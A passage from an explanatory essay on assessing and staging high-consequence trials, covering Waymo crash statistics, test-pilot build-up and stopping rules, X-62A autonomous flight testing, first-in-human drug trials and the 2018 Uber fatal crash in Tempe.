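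These calculations also assume that trials are independent. Driving a robot down the same empty corridor 10,000 times may provide no more evidence than driving it down once. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when an assessor can't rule out such dependence, more runs without failure can eventually reduce conservative confidence that the system's failure rate is below the limit. The long record might then mean that the runs are repeating each other and that the failure rate is slightly above the limit.

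### Do driverless cars crash less?

Crashes are much more common than deaths, so researchers can measure crash rates with far fewer miles of driving. The best independent comparison so far is the July 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund.

Robotaxi crash reports were hard to compare with reports of human drivers' crashes. Until 2025, a federal order made robotaxi companies report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues took 1,692 robotaxi reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, happened without the automation engaged, or involved no real crash. They read the company's description of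 each of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. About 22% of the 736 met that standard, including doubtful cases.

Of these, 64 involved Waymos with nobody in the driver's seat, over about 50 million miles. This is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, excluding motorways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. In its own September update, Waymo (2026) reported a similar figure of 82% fewer injury crashes, over many more miles and using a different method.

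Chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference this large. There are other reasons to be careful with it:

- Judging which crashes people would report is subjective, and many descriptions were vague or partly blacked out.
- Nearly half of the Waymos in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt.
- Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. The study had no mileage by speed limit with which to correct for this.
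- The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one.

Waymo was also the only company that published its mileage, so the result covers only its fleet. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, which Waymo's record would not have predicted. In the IIHS press release *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president called the cars safer "on a limited scale" and said the present data system couldn't monitor a large expansion.

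### What about deaths?

None of the 64 crashes was fatal. Human drivers in the same places were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles and would have none about a third of the time. The absence of deaths in the study is therefore very weak evidence that the fleet is less deadly than human drivers.

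Waymo's longer record is more informative. At the same human rate, the expected number over 271.3 million miles is

4,895 ÷ 222 billion × 271.3 million ≈ 6.

These are vehicles involved in fatal crashes, so a fatal collision between two cars counts twice. Six involvements correspond to perhaps three or four crashes, each with at least one death. The national rate that Kalra and Paddock used gives a similar figure of about three deaths.

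*Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026) lists three fatal crashes involving Waymos up to August 2026. In January 2025 an empty Waymo was one of several vehicles in a collision in San Francisco. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Arizona hit the back corner of a Waymo and was then struck by a second vehicle. In August 2026 an SUV in Dallas hit a pedestrian, who was thrown against a Waymo in the opposite lane (also reported in CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car*, 2026). The Dallas crash falls outside the 271.3 million miles, because it happened after June and Dallas isn't one of the five areas, so the count for those miles is two fatal crashes, compared with an expected six.

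A count of two is encouraging, but a fleet with the human rate would have two or fewer fatal involvements about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit. Put another way, the 95% upper bound for Waymo is 2.3 fatal involvements per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate of 2.2. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison and doesn't yet report deaths separately.

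According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of the three. Leaving them out would bring the count to zero but hardly change the conclusion, because the human figure also includes drivers who did nothing wrong, and they would have to come out too. If that removed half of the six, three would remain, and a fleet as bad as human drivers would still have none about 5% of the time.

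The estimate of six is rough. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 6.7 per million miles, after adjusting for the streets its cars use most and for unreported injuries. Teoh and colleagues use police reports for whole urban areas and put the rate at 1.3. A similar adjustment could change the expected number of fatal crashes considerably, so the difference between 5% and 6% is not reliable.

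The evidence about serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo calculates that it had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, which works out at about 3 instead of 58. If both fatal crashes are among the three, two-thirds of these crashes killed someone, compared with around a tenth for human drivers. Three crashes are too few to estimate a share, but this is a good reason not to assume that deaths have also fallen by 95%.

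It seems more likely than not that driverless Waymos are involved in fewer deaths per mile than human drivers on the same streets. The deaths alone don't establish this, and a few more fatal crashes could change that assessment. Counting Dallas, Waymo would need about 350 million miles to bring the upper bound on its rate below the human rate. In November 2026 a speeding car hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix, leaving one person with life-threatening injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis*. A fourth fatal crash would raise the miles needed to about 415 million.

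### Near misses and minor crashes

Because deaths are so rare, safety engineers also study events that could have killed someone. These events are good substitutes when only luck or a small difference in conditions kept them from being fatal.

In January 2026 a child ran into the road in front of a Waymo in Santa Monica. The car slowed from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit the child, who had minor injuries, according to Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026). The energy of an impact depends on the square of the speed, so an impact at 6 miles per hour has about an eighth of the energy of one at 17. On a faster road, the same events could be fatal. Engineers can study how soon the car saw the child and how hard it braked without waiting for a death.

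A near miss can also expose a fault that has not yet hurt anyone. Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo recalled almost its whole fleet after several cars drove past closed ramps into construction sites. Even one such incident shows that the fault exists, whatever the crash rate.

Minor crashes are a poor guide to fatal ones when their causes differ. Of the 186 Waymo crashes reported in Los Angeles County in 2026 by early October, 82 happened while the Waymo was stopped. We can learn a lot from those 82 about how other people drive, but very little about whether a Waymo will hit a crouching child. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. An overall reduction in crashes is an average over such types, and the types that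 kill people may be a small part of it.

The share of crashes that are fatal can also change. Suppose a software update halves the number of crashes but raises the share that kill someone from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 400. Deaths would rise by 25%. Waymo gives a similar reason for counting serious injuries and deaths together. If a change turned serious injuries into deaths, a count of serious injuries alone would make it look like an improvement.

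Improving a substitute measure can sometimes make the real outcome worse. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* describes injuries, mostly sprains and whiplash from sudden braking, to test drivers at Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. Engineers could reduce these injuries by making the cars brake less readily, but the cars might then hit more pedestrians.

Raw counts are also hard to interpret. Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road. If a team rewards low counts, people may just report less. Near misses are most useful when the team records the cause, the speed and who was in the way, and separates dangerous kinds from scrapes.

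### New software and new roads

All these calculations assume that the next mile resembles the earlier ones. This is doubtful when developers keep changing the car. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because dividing them would leave too few for comparison. This is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but it doesn't show that the latest release is safe.

Waymo drove about 220 million of its 271.3 million miles after 2024, or roughly 12 million a month. If the company replaced its software every month and counted only the current version's miles, a month without a fatal crash would give an upper bound on the fatal crash rate of 3 ÷ 12 million, or 25 per 100 million miles, which is more than ten times the human rate. Discarding all earlier miles after every change would be too strict, since most changes are small, but keeping them all assumes that no change has introduced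 a new fatal fault.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* summarises work in which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply evidence from one software version to the next by assuming that the new version is an improvement. The development team has to justify that assumption with other evidence, such as simulation, because the old version's mileage can't show that the new one is better. Retraining can even make the record of unchanged parts weaker evidence. If a separate safety monitor has always caught the driving software's errors, the retrained software may make errors of a kind that the monitor has never had to catch.

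A new location has a similar effect. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities with hardly any snow, so it provides little evidence about icy roads or motorways. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu* reports that California later barred Waymos from motorways without a human driver, calling the cars an immediate danger to public safety. Some had entered work zones and tried to get round a police roadblock. The company's hundreds of millions of miles on city streets may have been as safe as its figures suggest, but they included few such situations.

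## How should a dangerous trial be staged and stopped?

A clean record on city streets is weak evidence of safety on motorways, so developers usually introduce a system to new conditions gradually. Test pilots call this build-up. They start in conditions they understand, move towards the dangerous ones in steps, and check the results of each step before taking the next. *AFTCI 91-202* (2022), a safety instruction from the US Air Force Test Center, says a team may need smaller steps when its predictions are missing or doubtful.

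Build-up limits how many people a hidden fault can hurt. Suppose a delivery robot has a fault that injures someone in one of every 200 meetings with a pedestrian, and the company takes a week to notice and withdraw its robots. With five robots that each meet ten people a day, the week includes 350 meetings and about two injuries. With 1,000 robots, it includes 70,000 meetings and about 350 injuries. The number of people hurt is roughly

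injuries per meeting × meetings per day × days until someone stops the trial.

Small early stages keep the second number low, and good stopping rules keep the third low.

### Five stages

For the delivery robot that sometimes misses a crouching child, the stages might look like this.

| Stage | New hazard | Evidence that opens the next stage | What sends the robot back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The team may trust a wrong model | No collisions at any planned speed, light level or position of the child | A collision |
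| Hardware on the bench, wheels off the floor | Moving parts and batteries can injure staff | Sensors, motors and stop button respond as the simulator predicted | A slower or weaker response than predicted |
| Closed site with dummies | The robot moves at its full weight and speed | 300 runs without touching a dummy | Contact with a dummy, or a path nobody can explain |
| Supervised use on a quiet pavement | Strangers and traffic are within reach | 3,000 meetings with pedestrians and no dangerous approach | A supervisor has to step in to prevent contact |
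| Wider use | More people, less supervision, and faults that the whole fleet shares | Injuries and near misses stay rare after each expansion | An injury, or a new kind of near miss |

The rule of three gives a bound on the failure rate that is ten times lower on the pavement than in the hall. The run counts are illustrative, but the standard should rise once a failure can hurt a child. If the fence holds and staff are protected, the first three stages are ordinary trials. The fourth is high-consequence even with a supervisor, so the team should answer the six screening questions again before starting it.

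A stage can be divided into smaller steps. The robot has one twenty-fifth as much kinetic energy at 1 mile per hour as at 5, so the first pavement runs should be slow. A software agent can go through similar stages, starting with a simulated account, then a copy of real data, and then a few real accounts.

After a failure, the robot should go back to the earliest stage at which the team can reproduce the problem. If the robot hits a dummy in the hall but the team can't reproduce the collision in the simulator, the simulator models something incorrectly, and the tests the robot passed there are weaker evidence that it is safe.

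### Why simulation results may not transfer

*AirGym* (2025), which covers learned control of small drones, attributes the gap between simulation and reality to differences in the drones' motion, controller biases and camera images. These differences matter most in fast, agile flight.

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an aircraft whose controller learned in simulation to intercept a target. Misses in the first real flights were hard to interpret because either the controller or the target-tracking system could have caused them. When the researchers removed tracking from the test by using a virtual target, the controller could intercept it.

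The flights also revealed a behaviour that more runs in the same simulator could not have shown, because each simulated run ended when the aircraft reached the target. In real flights, the aircraft flew through the virtual target and carried on, and the controller tried to find the target again. In three of six runs against a stationary target, it did so with an aggressive manoeuvre that could be dangerous near other aircraft.

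Timing also differed, because the controller had trained with 40 to 50 updates a second but earlier flights supplied only 10 to 20. An aircraft flying at 20 metres per second travels about half a metre between updates at the faster rate and up to two metres at the slower rate.

Wang and Zhao (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Maneuver Control of a Variable-Pitch MAV*, used several methods to narrow the gap between simulation and reality for a small drone. They measured the real drone and adjusted the simulator to match (system identification), varied the simulator's settings from run to run so that the program couldn't rely on their exact values (domain randomization), and started training with easy tasks (curriculum learning). The drone could then do flips in the real world without further training there.

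These methods help, but a team can vary only what it has thought of. The interceptor's designers would have needed to think about what happens after the target. Simulation is therefore better at finding faults than at ruling them out, and passing it should qualify the robot only for bench tests.

### One change at a time

New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains why some tests look like cheating. Engineers who want to test how well a laser weapon focuses may give it the target's flight path in advance, so that tracking errors don't affect the result.

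Changing one condition at a time makes a failure easier to trace, but it misses combinations. Starship's explanation of the Tallinn bus accident lists five circumstances. If each can be present or absent, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A team that starts with none of them and then tries each alone will run six trials and miss the other 26 combinations, including the one in Tallinn. The team could easily run all 32 in simulation, then try the worst few on a closed site.

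### Hold points and stopping rules

A hold point is a place in a test programme where work stops until someone has reviewed stated evidence. A stopping rule is a condition, fixed beforehand, that ends or pauses a trial. The team should write both before it has any results, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons why a failure doesn't count.

Demsher (2025), in *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook*, draws on practice at Edwards Air Force Base in California and advises that a safety instruction should specify who acts, when and how often. It should use "shall" and avoid phrases such as "if able". For the delivery robot, a good rule might be: "The observer at the kerb shall stop the robot whenever it comes within one metre of a person at more than 1 mile per hour."

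Some rules should apply before anything has gone wrong. Engineers at Edwards monitor certain measurements live because safety depends on them, and a test generally doesn't go ahead if any of them is unavailable. A robot team could likewise stop a run whenever it loses the video link.

The Edwards teams also stop for "unexpected test events", which don't have to involve an injury. They include:

- damage nobody planned for
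- going beyond a safety limit
- results worse than the simulation predicted
- a hazard that occurs more often than expected, or for reasons nobody fully understands
- a safeguard that fails to prevent a hazard.

The team suspends the test and consults a safety officer from outside the project. If the officer confirms the event, unrelated tests may continue, but only the person who approved the suspended test, or someone more senior, can restart it.

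Stopping should be much easier than restarting. The USAF Test Pilot School's *Flight Test Brevity Codes* gives "terminate", "abort" and "knock-it-off" as the calls for stopping. In its examples, the control room or the test aircraft makes the call, the others repeat it, and the caller gives the reason. Teams often disagree about exactly what these calls mean, so they need to agree on definitions and practise the calls before the flight. The school considers it better to say the wrong thing in an emergency than to say nothing.

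The codes also include a pause in countdowns to irreversible events, so that someone can object. The person counting must release the transmit button during the pause, because nobody else can get through while it is pressed. A team about to give a software agent access to live records could add a similar pause.

### How test pilots analyse a hazard

Before a flight, the team at Edwards fills in a test hazard analysis for each danger the test creates or worsens. If learned software were to fly a fighter towards another aircraft, one entry might look like this.

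| Part of the analysis | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The software keeps flying towards the other aircraft |
| Causes | Wrong position data, or a situation absent from training |
| Effect | A collision that kills both crews |
| Controls | Simulate every scenario first, and start with the aircraft far apart |
| Corrective actions | A pilot switches the software off and turns away |

Controls make a hazard less likely to occur, and corrective actions keep it from becoming an accident if it does. The Air Force instruction also ranks the ways to reduce risk. The best is to design the danger out or not run the test, followed by a safer test method, safety devices and warnings, and finally procedures and training. Relying mainly on an alert pilot therefore ranks near the bottom.

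Reviewers then rate how bad the accident would be and how likely it is over the whole test, assuming the safeguards are in place. For an accident that could kill, the risk is high if the chance is above one in a thousand, medium if it is between one in a thousand and one in a million, and low if it is below that. The risk level determines who must approve the test.

A test's overall risk level is at least as high as that of its worst hazard, and often higher. Suppose a test has five separate hazards, each with a 0.05% chance of killing someone. Each is a medium risk, but together they carry about a 0.25% chance of a death, which is a high risk.

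These percentages look more precise than they are. Demsher acknowledges that test programmes can rarely calculate meaningful probabilities for new systems, so reviewers mostly use verbal descriptions. For example, if an accident has happened in similar testing, they normally put the chance of an accident above 10%.

### A fighter flown by learned software

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that software can fly, with safety pilots on board. *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), published by the US defence research agency DARPA, describes how the agency's programme went from simulated dogfights to real flights in under three years. The first flights took place in December 2022, and the X-62A had made 21 by September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024).

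The team flew defensive manoeuvres before trying nose-to-nose attacks against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots could switch off the software independently, but never had to during the dogfights.

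This was an achievement, but 21 flights is a small sample. Even if none had involved a dangerous error, they would rule out only error rates above about 13% per flight. The safety pilots also offered little protection when the aircraft were closest. If the aircraft were approaching each other at 1,200 miles per hour, 2,000 feet gave the pilots little more than a second to react.

It is reasonable to change learned software often, and more than one thing at a time, if a separate layer of protection stays the same and works whatever the software does. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, credits a "safety trip system" with letting the team fly updated agents again within hours.

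*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) shows how much such a layer can restrict a flight. In the proposed test it analyses, a neural network would fly an aircraft in formation with another. The team would plan and simulate every scenario beforehand, keep the flight within a smaller range of conditions than the aircraft could handle, and have a person fly the aircraft to and from the test range.

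In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) built an automatic limiter for the X-62A jet. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft immediately began a standard recovery, such as returning to level flight. Suppose the jet is diving through 12,000 feet and the lowest permitted altitude is 10,000. If the recovery would use 1,500 feet, the real margin is 500 feet, not 2,000. As this margin shrinks, the limiter gradually mixes the recovery into the pilot's commands, and it takes over completely if necessary. A robot's stopping rule should likewise allow for the distance the robot needs to stop.

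In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the limiter kept the aircraft within every limit on g-force, altitude and area, even when a human pilot tried to break them. But learned software might make errors that a pilot wouldn't think to try, and the predictions are only as accurate as the aircraft model they rely on.

The next steps have been to remove simplifications. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the X-62A did not yet use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. In April 2026, an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a real T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, but outsiders cannot calculate a success rate because it gives neither the number of attempts nor how often a safety pilot took over. A parallel campaign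 tested stricter rules to keep the software within limits set by its operators. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* describes plans to add a radar and more computing power.

### Safeguards that fail together

A safety pilot and an automatic limiter are two barriers against the same accident. If each fails 1 time in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000.

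But if a tenth of each barrier's failures have a cause that disables both, that cause occurs 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of the time. The remaining failures coincide (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.000081 of the time. Both barriers therefore fail together 0.001081 of the time, or about 1 time in 930, which is more than ten times as often as in the simple calculation.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two barriers both fail | Three barriers all fail |
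|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | about 1 in 930 | about 1 in 1,000 |

The table assumes that the common cause disables every barrier at once. In the bottom row, a third barrier of the same kind adds almost no protection, so the team would do better to look for the common cause.

Listing what each barrier needs to work, such as power, a sensor, a network or an attentive person, can show which barriers could fail together. A delivery robot might have automatic braking and a remote operator with a stop button, but if both rely on the same camera, both may miss a crouching child at dusk. A bumper switch that cuts power to the motors needs neither the camera nor the network. However, it acts only on contact, so it is useful only if the robot is moving slowly enough not to injure anyone it touches.

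Teams usually don't know what share of a new system's failures have a common cause, and measuring it would take the amount of testing that Butler and Finelli warned about. A cautious team would assume 10% unless it has good reasons for a lower figure.

### Dosing one person first

On 13 March 2006, a clinic in London gave six healthy men TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It was the drug's first trial in people. *Dynamics of a Cytokine Storm* explains that T cells, which are part of the immune system, normally need two signals to become active, but TGN1412 could activate them with only one. The T cells released a flood of cytokines, molecules that control inflammation. All six men became critically ill, and *Living in LALA land?* reports that some had permanent injuries.

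The clinic's starting dose was a small fraction of one that had apparently done monkeys no harm. But the drug was far more potent in people, perhaps because of a subtle difference in the molecule it binds to. A simulator that leaves something out creates the same problem. The monkeys had released small amounts of cytokines, and *TGN1412* argues that this hint should have made the researchers more cautious.

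The clinic dosed the men about ten minutes apart. If a reaction takes an hour to appear, a clinic working at that rate will have dosed six people before the first falls ill. If the clinic instead waits a day after the first dose, only one person will have been dosed when the reaction appears.

How much this helps depends on how many people react to the drug. The table gives the average number harmed among six volunteers, assuming that any reaction appears during the wait and that the clinic then stops.

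| Chance that a person reacts | All six together | One first, then five together | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.75 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1 | 0.74 |

All six men given the drug in the TGN1412 trial reacted, so dosing one man first would probably have spared the other five. If a drug causes a reaction in only one person in five, the first person is usually fine, and the clinic then exposes the other five together. Dosing everyone one at a time works better and takes only a few more days. The first volunteer still faces the full risk of the drug under any schedule.

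An expert inquiry led by Gordon Duff recommended dosing people one after another in such trials, with time to observe each person. A company with a fleet of robots can do the same by installing new software on one robot first. It should choose a robot that operates in typical conditions, because a day on an empty street would show little.

### Where staging fails

Waiting between stages of a trial helps only if the harm appears during the wait. In January 2016 a clinic in Rennes, France, was testing the drug BIA 10-2474. Volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 milligrams, and ten daily doses of up to 20, without serious harm. Six men then began taking 50 milligrams a day. One fell ill on the evening of the fifth day, but instead of stopping, the clinic gave the other five their next dose the following morning. The first man died within a week, and four of the others also needed hospital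 treatment. The earlier stages had seemed to go well because the harm needed several larger doses to develop.

Harm from the hospital's AI agent could take even longer to notice, since doctors might not look for a deleted scan for months. The hospital can't reasonably wait that long after every step, but it can keep the backups until doctors would have needed the scans. This may allow someone to repair the error, though it doesn't reveal it any sooner.

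Some behaviour appears only in large fleets. Five robots form 10 pairs that might meet on a narrow pavement, while 1,000 robots form 499,500. Two robots that each wait for the other to pass could block the pavement, and a small trial might never show it. A large fleet may also depend on one server, so a fault that would stop five robots can stop all 1,000 at once, some of them in the middle of a road. Simulating the whole fleet and updating a few robots at a time should help, but running old and new software side by side may create new problems.

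Hold points can also fail because people want to get past them. Suppose an unsafe robot has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the team repeats the test ten times without fixing the fault, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The team should therefore record every attempt and require a stated change before each new one.

Demsher acknowledges schedule pressure but advises safety officers not to sign until the documents are ready. Even accelerated tests must go through every required review. The person who will approve the test should normally not attend the safety review meeting, because a senior person's presence might influence the reviewers. The FAA (2021), which regulates US civil aviation, forbids the people who fly a medium-risk test from approving its risk plan.

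In a statement carried in EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the Test Pilot School praises the 2026 campaigns for finishing all ground testing within three months, on "compressed timelines". A well-designed safety layer may make that pace reasonable. But if a programme has promised a flight on a certain date, a reviewer who finds a problem the week before will struggle to delay it. Managers can reduce this pressure by including time and money in the original plan for failing each hold point at least once.

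## What have public road trials taught?

Companies that test cars on public roads are also under pressure to move quickly. In autumn 2017 Uber cut the crew of each self-driving test car from two people to one, partly to run more cars. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Hers was the first recorded pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car.

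The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, used the car's own data to reconstruct the collision in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's sensors and software. At the wheel was a safety driver, whose job was to take over when the automation erred.

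### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at 44 miles per hour when its radar first detected Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | A vehicle or an unknown object, switching several times | Standing still, or moving along the next lane |
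| 2.6 | A bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so it planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | In the car's path, an emergency, but it held off braking |
| 0.2 | A bicycle | It sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The software used an object's type and past movement to predict its path. But each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her past positions and treated her as a new object with no known speed. When it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle for long enough to predict her movement, it predicted that she would travel along the lane rather than across it. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

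Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before braking whenever only very hard braking could prevent a collision, so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres. The safety driver was supposed to handle real emergencies, but the car gave no alert when the second began. When it ended, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it was too late to prevent it, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

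Braking too late to prevent a collision can still save a life. Uber later removed the delay and let the braking force build up four times as fast. By a rough calculation, a car that began braking 1.2 seconds before impact with those settings would have hit Herzberg at about 23 miles per hour. In a 2011 analysis for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Brian Tefft estimated that a pedestrian's average risk of death is about 10% at that speed and 50% at 42 miles per hour.

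The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off because the two sets of radar could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with the braking on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result. But a British research centre re-enacted the crash with a dummy and also found that the standard car either avoided the collision or slowed down a lot.

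The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about a second before it, and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start reacting in time.

### What Uber could have known

Uber could have recognised the trial as high-consequence before the first run on a public road. An SUV at 45 miles per hour has more than 4,000 times the kinetic energy of the delivery robot at 5, and it could hit pedestrians. A safety driver makes a death less likely, but the trial is still high-consequence.

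Uber also knew about the hazard of pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. It trained its safety drivers with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and the drivers told investigators they routinely met such pedestrians.

There was little warning in the cars' record. Uber's fleet had driven this 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. By the rule of three, 50,000 independent runs without a death only rule out a risk of death above about 1 in 17,000 per run.

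Three of Uber's decisions should have made it answer the screening questions again. It switched off Volvo's automatic braking because the radars interfered with each other, delayed its own braking because false alarms were common, and removed the second person because a new tablet had made it easier to take notes, which had been that person's main task. Each decision made the trial depend more on the one person left in the car.

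Uber had signs that this safeguard was failing. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 safety drivers breaking its ban on phones, and it dismissed nine and retrained nine. It had cameras facing the drivers but seldom looked at the recordings unless someone reported a problem. Edwards Air Force Base treats a safeguard's failure to prevent a hazard as a reason to suspend the test.

Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management. Other companies were more cautious about staffing their test cars. Cruise, which General Motors owned, put two people in each car, according to Fortune (2019).

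When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it adopted most of the precautions that a high-consequence rating would have suggested. It could have taken most of them before the crash. Each car again had two people in it. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and reported the lapse to a supervisor. Volvo's braking system stayed on. Uber limited the cars to a one-mile loop and to 25 miles per hour, at which a car has less than a third of the kinetic energy it has at 45.

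The NTSB gave the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of protection against inattention as contributing factors, and blamed all three on an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, which it said may have been due to the effects of drugs.

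The safety driver was the only one of these people and organisations to be prosecuted. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The driver was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family. The outcome may be legally right, but it is a poor guide for anyone planning a trial, because convicting a driver does not restore the missing automatic braking or the second person in the car.

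### Why a safety driver is a weak barrier

People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked volunteers to do a flight-like task while an automatic system monitored some gauges for them. The volunteers caught about four-fifths of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but about a third when it was constant.

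Improving the automation may not make a trial safer if the safety driver becomes less attentive. In an invented example, a car makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles and the driver misses 2% of them, which leaves one uncorrected error every 50,000 miles. If engineers cut the car's errors to a tenth, but the driver gets bored and misses 20%, there is still one uncorrected error every 50,000 miles. An engineer who counts only the car's errors would report a tenfold improvement.

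Watching the road may not be enough to prevent a crash either. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues published tests in which 76 people supervised a car that seemed to drive itself very reliably round a test track. After about half an hour the car failed to avoid an obstacle in its lane. Twenty-one people hit the obstacle even though they were looking at it, so a camera that checks where a driver is looking would not have detected the problem. Many of these drivers apparently expected the car to avoid the obstacle.

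Reminders to pay attention help, but drivers adapt to them. In 2024, US insurance researchers reported a month-long study of 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and keeps its distance but needs constant supervision. They received 3,858 warnings to pay attention. The drivers learned how the warnings were timed and responded quickly enough to stop them from escalating, though a quick response doesn't prove that a driver is watching the road.

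Even an alert driver needs time to take over. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, with averages in individual experiments ranging from under one second to almost 20 seconds. In 2.7 seconds, a car travels about 54 metres at 45 miles per hour, or about 30 metres at 25, before any braking takes effect.

Most of these studies used ordinary drivers, often in simulators, and trained safety drivers may well do better. But many of the drivers in the studies got a clear request to take over, while the Uber car did not sound an alert until 0.2 seconds before impact.

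A second person in a test car can watch the road and notice when the first has stopped watching. After the Tempe crash, Pennsylvania issued guidance that any test car going faster than 25 miles per hour should have two people in the front, or one with extra training. Speed is a sensible dividing line, but two people can both get bored and miss the same hazard.

### Injuries to test drivers

Safety drivers are also at risk. In September 2026 the news site TechCrunch reported on workplace injury records that companies had filed with the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 injuries caused by sudden braking and swerving at Waymo and Zoox in 2024 and 2025.

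Eleven of these came from the 2025 records of Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo. According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, one driver in Phoenix couldn't work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no apparent reason. Zoox's test drivers said that in July 2026 its cars were still braking too hard, at almost any speed, when the software detected something that wasn't there.

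Uber had delayed its car's braking so that it wouldn't brake hard for false alarms. When Uber removed the delay and kept to 25 miles per hour, it reported no increase in this kind of braking. Lower speeds make it easier to protect both the person inside the car and people on the road.

The records leave out too much to show how dangerous the job is:

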